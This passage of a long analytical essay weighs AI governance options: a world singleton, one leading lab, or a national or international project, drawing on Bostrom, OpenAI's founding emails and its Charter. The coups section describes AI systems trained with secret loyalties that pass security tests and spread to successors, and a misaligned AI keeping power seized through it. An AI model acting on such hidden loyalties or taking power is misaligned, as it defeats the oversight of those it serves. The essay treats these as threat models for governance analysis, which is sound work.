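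Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He does not say whether, overall, the benefits of surveillance and global governance outweigh their dangers. The economist Robin Hanson is more doubtful. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), he questions whether technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance. A defender of the singleton must therefore go beyond the hypothesis and judge that a black ball is likely enough to justify a singleton, and that a singleton would be less dangerous than a black ball.

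### Rivals inside the singleton

A singleton would have no outside rivals of equal power, but ministries, provinces or research teams inside it could still compete. Two teams in a world laboratory might each hide bad test results to get the authorities to choose their design. They might compete more fiercely than companies do, because whoever controlled the chosen system might control everything else.

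The reply is that a singleton has the power to stop such a contest, as a state can close a dangerous factory. Separate developers have nobody above them who can do that. But the singleton's leaders must first learn of the danger, and they may depend on reports from the teams that are racing. One could define a singleton more strictly, as an agency with no harmful rivalry inside it. The second premise would then be true by definition, but such an agency would be much harder to create.

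### Would it take its time?

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team with no rivals chooses full safety because it loses nothing by waiting. But a real ruler may be impatient. Suppose another year of tests would raise the chance of success from 90% to 91%, and the ruler values success next year 5% less than success today. Launching now is worth 0.90 to the ruler, while waiting is worth 0.91 × 0.95, or about 0.86, so the ruler launches now, even without a rival. Old age, illness, a promise to the public or a belief that the tests have already found every problem could have the same effect.

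Bostrom describes something similar from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, but they kept working after Germany surrendered in May 1945. This suggests that a project can continue after the rivalry that started it has ended, once it has staff, money and an achievable goal. The evidence is limited, though, because the United States was still at war with Japan and had reason to worry about the Soviet Union.

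Bostrom treats patience as separate from being a singleton. A summary of his next chapter in *Superintelligence 8* defines a "wise singleton" as one that has no opponents, is internally coordinated, and is also patient and aware of risks to humanity's survival. A singleton could have the first two qualities without the others. Defenders of a singleton can fairly answer that it would at least be free to wait, whereas a developer in a close race may lose its influence by waiting. So a singleton could be careful, but whether it would be depends on who runs it and what they want.

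### Forming one without a war

Trying to form a singleton could cause the dangers it is meant to prevent. If one state seems about to gain permanent control over the others, the other states have a reason to race harder, steal its technology or attack while they still can. A commenter on Grace's guide mentions Operation Opera, in which Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from building a bomb. A state that expected to lose its independence for good would have more at stake than Israel did. Bostrom also warns that creating a singleton by force is risky when its opponents are powerful.

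A careful laboratory with good intentions might not reassure anyone by announcing that it will take control only long enough to stop reckless rivals. Foreign governments cannot check what it will do afterwards, and they would be foolish to stake their survival on its word. If the laboratory works in secret instead, it gives up the outside scrutiny that might have caught its mistakes.

States could try to form a singleton by consent, which would avoid much of this danger. Bostrom expects support to grow if coordination problems become more serious and more obvious. But his examples, the League of Nations and the United Nations, each followed a world war, and neither became a singleton. After the Second World War, the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology. Dialogue Review recounts that the plan failed when Stalin saw that the American side could easily outvote his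 own. States might not have decades to negotiate over superintelligence, and a disaster severe enough to unite them could be the one they wanted to avoid.

Bostrom adds that trying to prevent a singleton can also be dangerous. If one were already forming peacefully, states that fought to stop it could start a war themselves. This reply applies only when a singleton is already well on the way to forming by consent, so it doesn't justify a single laboratory trying to create one.

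### Mistakes and lock-in

States also go bad, but other states usually survive them. Bostrom lists several ways a world of many states limits the damage. Rivals may overtake a country with a ruinous economy. Its people may emigrate, foreign technology may reach it, and reformers can point to places that do better. A bad singleton would face none of these checks. Even honest rulers might not notice a mistake, because they would have no other country's policies to compare with their own.

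A mistake could also become permanent. Lock-in means that one group, or one set of values, keeps control for so long that later generations have no real chance to change it. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent every internal challenge. Human rulers die, and their successors often want something different, but a government could copy an AI administrator exactly and use the copies to check each other for any change in their aims. Even well-meaning founders could lock in a serious wrong. If a world government had fixed its moral code in 1700, slavery would probably still be lawful.

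Supporters have proposed ways to keep a singleton open to change. It could hold elections, or keep a variety of societies within its borders so that people could compare them. It could also intervene very little. Bostrom suggests a superintelligence that would guarantee security, leave other matters to people and go almost unnoticed. One commenter on Grace's guide describes an AI that lets human development continue normally and blocks only catastrophes.

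But even a minimal singleton must be stronger than anyone it may have to stop, so its subjects would depend on its restraint. It could not easily make a credible promise to hold elections, because no outsider could punish it for cancelling them. An oversight body inside it would have the same trouble lasting as Larkmoor's panel, and dismissed members could not take their case to a foreign court or start a rival laboratory. Supporters' one remaining strong answer is that extinction is permanent too. Someone who thinks a race is very likely to end in extinction may reasonably prefer a small chance of a good singleton if nothing less drastic would work.

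### When the staff cannot refuse

The danger of misrule does not begin only after a singleton exists. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow failed partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could remove that obstacle:

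- **Open loyalty to one leader.** A head of government or a military commander replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey that person. Nobody is left who could refuse an unlawful order, leak the plan or resign in protest.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI project trains its systems to serve him while they appear to serve everyone. The systems pass their security tests, and if they help to design their successors, they can pass the hidden loyalty on. The army may eventually install them in its own weapons.
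- **Exclusive access.** A few people inside a developer or government keep the best system for themselves. They use its skill in strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking to gain power step by step, while their opponents have nothing comparable.

These mechanisms are forecast from plausible capabilities, and no one has carried out such a coup. They matter to the hope that a careful group would form a benign singleton, because that group would have the strongest AI, few people with full access, and little need for human staff, which is most of what a coup requires.

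A reader's comment on the same work connects this to loss of control. A person who seizes power through AI has to trust the AI with the takeover, and can't easily use humans to keep it in check at the same time. If the AI is misaligned, meaning its real aims differ from its users' aims, it could then keep the power for itself, and the plotter would have removed the people most likely to notice.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers forbid such uses, audit their models for secret loyalties and give several parties access to their most capable systems. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical functions from more than one independent supplier. A singleton could imitate some of this by dividing its army and its computing clusters among separate institutions. This would protect its subjects only as long as the agency at the top could not merge the institutions again,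 which would mean that the agency was not really supreme.

### What a world of many powers must solve

Rejecting a singleton does not solve the problems that made it attractive. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes the alternative, which others call a multipolar world, as a long period, or a fairly stable balance, in which many AIs have roughly similar power. The safety of such a world depends heavily on whether good systems can restrain bad ones.

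Suppose each superintelligence has an 80% chance of being safe, independently of the others. With five, the chance that at least one is safe is over 99.9%, but the chance that all five are safe is only 33%. Five are therefore much better than one if a single safe system can protect everyone, but much worse if a single unsafe system can destroy everyone. In practice the chances would not be independent, because developers copy each other's methods and may all make the same mistake. This correlation reduces both the benefit and the danger of having more systems.

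A multipolar world would also have to last, which would require keeping competitors from cutting precautions and detecting any project that was secretly pulling ahead. If dangerous tools became cheap, it would have to keep them from the few people who want to cause mass destruction. Over a longer period, the states or AIs that seized resources most aggressively might crowd out the rest, even if nearly everyone disliked the result.

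The balance might end in a singleton anyway. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes how a second technological leap could give one of several superintelligences a decisive advantage, or how they might unite by treaty to avoid wars and arms races. Under a narrower treaty that covered only dangerous AI, states could keep their armies and their right to leave, provided that inspectors could see each laboratory's work and other states could respond before a cheating state gained a decisive lead.

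## One lab staying ahead of all others

A company can try for a much smaller version of what a singleton offers. Under the single-lab plan, one careful laboratory gets far enough ahead to build superintelligence first and spends part of its lead on making the system safe. Governments keep their powers and rivals carry on, but the rivals are too far behind to make the laboratory hurry. For this to work, several things have to be true near the end:

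- The laboratory's lead is at least as long as the extra safety work takes.
- It knows roughly how long the lead is. If it thinks rivals are closer than they are, it rushes for nothing, and if it thinks they are further away, they may overtake it during its tests.
- It can keep its methods secret, because a rival that learns them may catch up quickly.
- Its money comes without strings, so nobody can demand a product or a faster schedule in return.
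- Its leaders recognise when they are close, and are willing to slow down then.

These conditions conflict. If every lab keeps its work secret, none can measure its lead. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the leaders would slow down, so everyone else has to trust them.

### DeepMind around 2015

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, imagined the company as a cross between the Manhattan Project and Bell Labs, the research centre of the telephone company AT&T, according to Mint. He initially pictured the team finishing the work in a bunker. Ilya Sutskever, later OpenAI's chief scientist, also planned a doomsday bunker, according to Fortune (2025).

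Mallaby's biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026) draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, as well as on his rivals and critics. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about it, describes Hassabis as wanting to be a pure scientist but also identifying with Ender Wiggin, a fictional boy with a pivotal role in an encounter between two kinds of intelligence. Someone who wants that role may take the responsibility seriously but also find it hard to let anyone else have the role.

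In 2015 DeepMind was probably closer to the single-lab plan than any developer has been since. Google had bought it in 2014 for $650 million, so it had what Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) calls "a parent company that prints cash". Google also owned DeepMind's strongest rival, Google Brain, and could have slowed both labs without negotiating with anyone.

But DeepMind's money and computers came from Google. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and that DeepMind had rented 5,000 of them for AlphaGo, its Go-playing system. He had heard that Brain's experiments used up DeepMind's quotas. These were a competitor's guesses, but if they were roughly right, DeepMind depended on its strongest rival for equipment.

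### How the warnings produced a rival

Founders who want support for a careful lab have to persuade people that AI will be extraordinarily powerful and that the wrong developer could cause a disaster. Investors and engineers who believe this also learn that AI may be the most valuable thing they could work on. If they doubt that the leading lab is the right developer, they have a reason to start another.

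OpenAI began as a proposal to develop AI before Google did. On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Musk was therefore already discussing a rival lab when the oversight board of Google's DeepMind met at his company SpaceX that August.

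In November Altman planned bylaws that would require the consent of OpenAI's board before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. The plan made no mention of training.

Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He was describing a competitor, and at the time he was trying to persuade his colleagues to pay more for staff.

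The mission attracted money and people. Musk wanted to announce a $1 billion commitment instead of $100 million, so that OpenAI would not look hopeless beside Google and Facebook. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, reported that one member of the team had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's laboratory, while OpenAI's founding salaries were $275,000 plus a small stake in Y Combinator's companies. Those salaries had started at $175,000, but OpenAI raised them after Altman heard, on the day of its launch, that DeepMind was about to make everyone large counteroffers. Before it had published anything, OpenAI had made it more expensive for everyone to keep good researchers.

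OpenAI's founders at first described a different route to safety. Brockman wrote in March 2016 that many AI agents of about equal capability could keep any one bad actor in check. But Sutskever had already told the other founders in January that OpenAI should share less of its science as it got closer to building AI. By July 2017, less than two years after OpenAI was set up to prevent one group from getting too far ahead, he wanted it to have the best results every year and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage".

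### The emails of September 2017

The hardware advantage would be expensive. Sutskever thought developers could build artificial general intelligence (AGI) with less than $10 billion of hardware. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. But OpenAI had only 600 GPUs and relied on donations, so in the summer of 2017 its leaders and Musk negotiated over turning it into a for-profit company. OpenAI (2024) published much of the correspondence in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* while Musk was suing the company. OpenAI chose what to include, although the main emails appear at length.

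Musk wanted to be chief executive and, according to a message from his go-between, to own between 50% and 60% of the shares. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly. He aimed for a board of roughly twelve, or probably sixteen if the board really ended up deciding the fate of the world. On a board of sixteen he would have about a quarter of the influence, and if everyone else opposed him, he added, "we should probably lose".

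On September 20 Sutskever and Brockman told him that they had made a mistake in nearly agreeing. Their main objections were these:

- The structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He said he did not want that, but his conduct in the negotiation suggested that control mattered to him a great deal.
- He might mean to give up control now and change his mind as the company got closer to AGI.
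- Musk had called their ability to leave their greatest power. They replied that once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter much more than any individual in it.
- Musk feared that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship, and they shared the fear. It made no sense to answer it with a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They admitted that the prospect of making money had kept them from raising the question of control earlier.

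Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He would stop funding OpenAI until the founders firmly committed to staying, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who paid for them to create a start-up. He had a point, because he was being asked to finance a laboratory whose founders might soon leave with what they had learned. But his funding also clearly came with conditions, since he could stop it during an argument.

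The objection in the emails applies to the single-lab plan in general. A lab's founders may sincerely intend to share power or slow down, but they have to act on that intention when abandoning it would gain them the most. By then the staff may have lost the power to hold them to it. Sutskever and Brockman wanted a structure that made a dictatorship impossible, but they did not describe one in their email.

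### More departures, more laboratories

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. According to OpenAI, he said that there needed to be a relevant competitor to Google and DeepMind and that he would build one himself. He founded xAI in 2023.

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to leave with people you trust and carry out your own. He was more critical in 2025, when he put more weight on leaders' honesty and told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that anyone who works for insincere leaders is contributing to something bad. So distrust was part of his reason for leaving, along with a different view of how to run a laboratory.

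Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, seven months after he voted to remove Altman as OpenAI's chief executive. The founders announced that the company would have one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence, and that its business model would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. They planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. This is close to the original single-lab plan, except that Safe Superintelligence started behind several much larger rivals.

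Each group could reasonably argue that it should lead, but together they made it harder for any lab to stay ahead. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, writes that the split between OpenAI and Anthropic led to a race-like dynamic, and Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the boom in generative AI might have come more slowly without their rivalry. This can't be tested, but Google, Facebook and Chinese companies had commercial reasons to build large models anyway, so distrust among safety-minded founders probably hastened a race that would have happened without them.

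### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. A few months later OpenAI made this a public commitment in its Charter, promising that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. People often call this the merge-and-assist clause, although the text does not mention a merger. OpenAI would settle the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

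The idea has some merit. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader could take full precautions and still win if the second team had bound itself to stop.

However, the wording makes it easy for OpenAI to avoid stopping, because OpenAI judges whether a rival is safety-conscious, how likely the rival is to succeed and whether it is ahead. Suppose OpenAI gives Anthropic a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and itself a 65% chance. Anthropic has passed the suggested threshold, but OpenAI can keep going on the grounds that it expects to get there first. In a close race, where a promise to stop would help most, each lab can honestly believe that it is ahead.

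There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever invoked the clause. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited it as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. Yet when OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in 2024, it asked investors not to back Anthropic, xAI or Safe Superintelligence, The Information reported. The request was not contractually binding, and it did not break the Charter if no rival had met the clause's condition. But if OpenAI had expected to help one of these labs finish its work, it would have had some reason to want that lab well funded.

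The Charter survived OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 and was still on its website in June 2026. Altman (2026) does not repeat the clause in *Our principles*. He expects periods of collaboration with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, a looser commitment that lets OpenAI keep competing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still competing in September 2026, although *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that OpenAI had by then been talking to the other two about safety for several weeks.

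Hassabis told Mint in 2026 that he expects AGI within two to three years, down from the three to five he gave earlier that year. If OpenAI's directors agreed with him about Google's prospects, they might soon have to decide whether Google is a safety-conscious project.

### How long leads last

Rivals have often misjudged who was ahead and by how much. In December 2018, Musk said OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%" unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. Its resources did change, and four years later it launched ChatGPT and overtook Google in the public's eyes. Mallaby told Axios that the big surprise was how effectively Google and Hassabis then "counterpunched", with a Gemini model that sent OpenAI into a "code red" in late 2025 to keep up.

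Public rankings give a rough idea of how long a lead lasts. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two anonymous answers, OpenAI's GPT-4 models held first place from the spring of 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed them in March 2024. First place has changed hands more often since then.

Labs that release open models, whose trained weights anyone can download, have also stayed fairly close behind the leaders. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in 2024 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. In October 2025, it used a combined index of many benchmarks and put the average delay at about three months. The methods differ, so the gap may not have shrunk by that much.

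A three-month lead gives a lab very little time to pause for safety work. A leader that waited sixteen weeks for an outside review, as the public did for METR's review of Anthropic's July models, could lose its whole lead before reading it. If AI doubled the speed of a follower's research, the follower could catch up about six weeks after the leader stopped.

These figures may understate the real lead because they cover only released models, and a developer can be much further ahead with a model it uses only internally. A follower that trains on a leader's published outputs may also catch up quickly without being able to go any further on its own. If AI-assisted research mainly helps whoever has the best model, future leads could be longer than past ones. Other labs would then have more reason to fear the leader, and to hurry before the lead became too large to close.

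### The case for a careful leader

Defenders of the plan can argue that it matters who leads even if no lab can hold a long monopoly. Anthropic describes its own existence as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. A leader can study dangerous behaviour in the newest models before anyone else has them, and OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work had come from its most capable models. Even a few months' lead might be enough to find a serious flaw and warn the other labs.

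Leaders also influence what their rivals consider normal. Amodei's September 2026 essay on pacing the frontier drew agreement from other chief executives within days. The same proposals would probably have had less effect coming from someone without a frontier model. In The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, Altman says OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that the work is safe, before training runs that it expects to make a model much more capable. He hopes other laboratories will build on the practice. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month and accepted a competitive disadvantage, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

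This is evidence that a leading developer can slow down and that others may listen. It supports having careful developers among the leaders more than having one far ahead of the rest. Altman himself now rejects the idea of one lab far ahead, arguing that no single laboratory should accumulate outsized power. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, he and Brockman write that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. A company with strong rivals has an interest in saying so, but Brockman had written something similar in March 2016, when OpenAI was a few months old.

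The single-lab plan would have better evidence behind it if an outside evaluator with access to unreleased models confirmed that one developer's lead was longer than the safety work would take. The developer's leaders would also have to say in advance which test results would make them stop, stop when those results came in, keep their staff and funding through the delay, and resume only after fixing the problem. If rivals used the delay to catch up and released a less safe system, the plan would have failed even though the developer kept its word.

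A government could prevent that by closing the rivals or absorbing them. OpenAI's founders thought of this early on. In July 2017, Brockman sketched the company's path as a nonprofit, then a for-profit company, then a "government project", and put only question marks for the date.

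## One national or international project

Brockman's "government project" could take several forms. Supporters of a single project agree that one programme should replace the competing developers, but disagree about who should own it, which countries should belong, who could stop it and how it should treat outsiders.

### Five models

Hassabis has said that he would have preferred to keep AI in the laboratory for longer. According to Financial Express, he wanted the best scientists to complete the last stages together in a "CERN-like effort", modelled on the European particle physics laboratory. They would have made sure they understood each step before taking the next, which he accepted might take one or two decades longer. Meanwhile, narrow systems such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, could have helped to produce medicines and new materials. His description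 does not cover who would own the laboratory or who could close it. He also sees advantages in AI's earlier release, because millions of users find faults that internal tests miss, and the public can get used to AI in small steps.

A national crash programme would put much more emphasis on speed. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Defense Department to give their orders priority. Despite the name, this plan could leave several companies competing for public money. A stricter version would nationalise the companies or merge them under one director.

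Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose one secure laboratory, supported by the states that sign a treaty, and a ban on advanced AI development everywhere else. The signatories would order cloud companies to refuse any training run above a fixed amount of computing power, and check that other members did the same. They would also withhold advanced chips from countries that stayed out or cheated. The laboratory would begin with systems about as capable as the best of 2023 and try to make them provably safe before building anything stronger. If it could not, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

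William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar prefer a commercial precedent: Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to own a global satellite network (*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, Forethought, 2025). MacAskill later turned this into a detailed plan in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026). The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that matter to the supply of chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). They would ban frontier training runs outside the project and hire companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic to build the system.

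In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving AGI development to companies. One or more developers would sell shares to people and governments worldwide, including strategic rivals. The host government would regulate the developers and could halt a dangerous project, but it would promise not to nationalise them. Bostrom thinks the present arrangement is already fairly close to this, so his proposal is partly an argument for keeping it.

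| Model | Owner | Members | Who could stop it | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN-like effort | Left open | The best scientists | Left open | Benefit from narrow systems |
| National crash programme | A government, or companies under contract to it | One country | Its government | Compete or go without |
| MAGIC | The states that sign the treaty | Any state may join | The members, under voting rules still to be written | May not build advanced AI and cannot buy advanced chips |
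| Intelsat-style project | Member states and other investors | Nine founders, then others | The United States can block any decision; six founders must approve major ones | Get cheap access and a share of the profits if they stop frontier training, and no AI trade if they do not |
| Open global investment | Shareholders | Anyone who can buy shares | The company's board and the host government | May buy shares |

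### Would one Western project be safer?

Merging the Western laboratories would end the rivalry between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) suggests that the gain would be smaller than it looks, because teams inside the project could still compete and a government could instead restrain separate companies by regulation. A merger would also end useful rivalry, such as companies looking for faults in each other's models and publishing safety research to appear responsible.

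A single project could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. Pooling American chips might lengthen it, giving the United States more time to stop between human-level AI and superintelligence, when safety work is especially valuable. But China might respond by merging its own laboratories or blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the best chips. A single project might also be slower, because it would have more bureaucracy and fewer independent ideas. In a hypothetical case where the lead starts at nine months, pooling might add four months, while bureaucracy takes away two and a Chinese merger takes away three, leaving a lead of eight. Even with a long lead, a government that had justified the project by the need to beat China might find it politically hard to pause.

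A single project could also raise or lower the risk that model weights are stolen. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without paying to train it. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could call on the government's best protection, but it would also be a more attractive target. Suppose rivals attack several separate companies four times in all, with a 10% chance of success each time. The chance that at least one attack succeeds is about 34%. If a single project halves the chance for each attack but attracts twelve attacks, the total rises to about 46%. Forethought thinks a merger would protect the weights better against weaker thieves than against China, which has the skill to steal them and would have a stronger motive after a merger.

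A single project would much more clearly increase the risk of concentrated power. It would make a coup easier because it would have closer ties to the president, no competitor with the expertise to expose its misconduct, and no commercial need to sell its best systems. The founders could write checks into its charter, but the project might ignore them once it was powerful enough. Competitors would be a check that it could not remove simply by deciding to. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* says that if progress became very fast, the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice.

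Forethought's researchers conclude that one Western project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because of this concentration of power, but they call the question very uncertain. Their conclusion depends partly on their belief that the risk from misaligned AI is below 10%, and a much higher estimate could make a merger the better choice. They also suggest a compromise in which a central project does only the initial training and safety tests, and private companies adapt and sell models nearly as good as the project's best.

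### An international project with brakes

MacAskill tentatively favours an international project, although he worries about concentrated power. He expects democratic governments to demand checks on each other, since each would fear another seizing the system. In his plan, the United States would have 52% of the votes and could decide most questions alone. Releasing models and setting their basic aims would require two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine).

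The physical safeguards may matter more than the votes. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If the technology allowed it, the project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, at least six of whom would have to agree to decrypt them. Sending soldiers into the data centres would then not automatically give the American government a working superintelligence.

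This arrangement does better on authority than any that relies on votes alone. It does worse on independence, because votes depend on equity, so the governments that decide whether to stop would lose money by stopping. A government that could use a kill switch alone could threaten to shut down the project whenever it wanted a better deal. If several governments had to agree, one determined member might persuade enough of the others to wait.

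MacAskill also wants the project to fund training runs three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, but he would accept that if the developers could then stop and start as they chose. The earlier arrival is worth accepting only if they do stop. Adding more member countries would make it harder for one government to abuse the project, but would also slow decisions and make secrets harder to keep.

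### Why the leader would join

The United States already has most of the leading developers, so it has little obvious reason to share them, but MacAskill suggests some. He expects the largest training run to cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade if present trends continue, and partners could pay part of that. American developers also depend on ASML in the Netherlands for the machines that print the most advanced chips. Talented foreigners may not want to help build a system that leaves their own countries powerless.

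Allies could also threaten to withhold those machines, sell them to China, close their markets to American AI or build a rival system together, as European countries did with Airbus. Forethought admits in its plan that such threats are far outside present politics. They would become more plausible if governments believed that AI was about to improve itself very quickly, but MacAskill thinks American leaders are more likely to come to see AI as closer to electricity or the internet.

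He adds that the threats may not need to be very credible, because the United States would give up so little. But the terms that make the plan acceptable to the US government also make it less able to constrain that government.

China has less reason to accept. MacAskill encourages it to join, and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make this easier, but assumes the United States would refuse to have China as a founder. A country that stayed outside and stopped frontier training would get cheap access to the project's models, promises to respect its sovereignty and part of the equity. The plan reserves 10% of the equity for such countries, half divided equally and half by population. If nearly every country qualified, China would receive about 1% of the project's equity. It could buy more, but it would still give up its own frontier laboratories for a minority stake in a project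 its main rival controls.

Bostrom would offer rivals a larger share. He suggests one country might hold up to about 20% of the leading company, and hopes Chinese investors with a stake in its success would feel less need to race or sabotage it. He accepts that this would not be enough to make rivals abandon their own efforts today. He also argues that shared ownership would be fairer than nationalisation, since an American state project would exclude 95.8% of the world's people from ownership. On the Gini scale, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means one person owns everything, he puts world share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92 and an equally owned American project at 0.96. This improvement is small, and wider ownership would not make it easier for the project to stop, because every new shareholder would have a reason to want it to continue.

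### Checking that nobody else is building

A ban on outside development depends on the members' ability to detect violations. Hausenloy and colleagues would do this by monitoring computing use, because large training runs need many specialised chips and cloud companies already record how much computing their customers use. They cite a 2023 estimate that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train a frontier model.

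One proposal would limit each training run to 10²⁴ operations, or basic steps of arithmetic. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-4 had already used about twenty times as many. The limit would also have to keep falling, as Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge, because better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing. If the computing needed for a given capability halved every year, the limit would have to drop to about 3 × 10²² within five years. Inspectors would then have to watch more and smaller clusters, many of them doing harmless work.

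China's DeepSeek showed that a rival can surprise observers who mainly track chips. Its R1 model, released in January 2025, needed much less money and infrastructure than comparable American systems. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) uses this case to argue that states must also track new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data. These are much harder to detect by satellite than data centres are, and an inspector who learns enough to judge them may also learn enough to copy them.

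A treaty could still work despite some cheating if the official project had a long lead, because a small secret effort might not catch up. But a state that suspected a larger secret effort would have to decide quickly whether to trust the inspectors, restart its own work or attack.

### Sabotage by rivals

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that if one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how the attacks might escalate from hacking and corrupting a model to destroying data centres or the chip supply chain.

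The threat of an attack might be enough to make both sides keep their AI below the dangerous level. *Against racing to AGI* points out that deterrence of this kind slows both sides, whereas a race speeds both up. But the same threat is a problem for a national crash programme, because a state that announced it was building superintelligence to outdo China would give China both a reason to attack and a target.

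Critics mostly doubt that states could monitor rivals' AI projects well enough to make such threats safely. In a hypothetical case, 20 of a rival's 1,000 AI projects are dangerous, and a spy agency recognises 90% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It raises 18 true alarms and 49 false ones, so nearly three-quarters of its alarms are false, and it misses two dangerous projects. The critic in AI Frontiers warns that fear of missing a dangerous project could lead each side to strike first, especially if a breakthrough took only hours or days.

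*Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identifies two other weaknesses: states have not agreed on what counts as a dangerous project, and sabotage may fail to deny a rival its progress. If AI also made projects very good at resisting spies and hackers, missiles would be the only remaining threat to them, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* considers dangerously unstable.

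The precedents that *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* mentions give limited reassurance. The United States and Israel used cyberattacks against Iran's nuclear programme. The United States also used them against North Korea's programme, but North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. The Allies sabotaged Nazi Germany's programme while already at war with Germany. None of these cases involved one nuclear power attacking another's most valuable industry in peacetime.

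*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, in AI Frontiers, defends MAIM by arguing that superintelligence gives states a reason to fight whether or not anyone adopts the proposal. That seems right, and it means the designers of a single project have to give powerful outsiders either a place in it or some other reason not to attack it.

### Four precedents

The Manhattan Project had a single military command, a huge budget and little outside supervision. About 130,000 people worked on it at its peak, and Hausenloy and colleagues cite its secrecy as evidence that a large project can protect dangerous knowledge. But Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed its secrets to Moscow. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the project existed, and that Harry Truman, the vice president, did not know of it until Franklin Roosevelt died. The project therefore kept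 its secrets from most American politicians but not from Stalin, and a safe AI project would need roughly the opposite.

Stalin rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of nuclear technology. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch called for a body that would own or manage every nuclear activity that threatened world security. Its inspectors could go anywhere, and no state could veto punishment for violations. The United States would dispose of its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. It was also developing its own bomb, which it tested in 1949.

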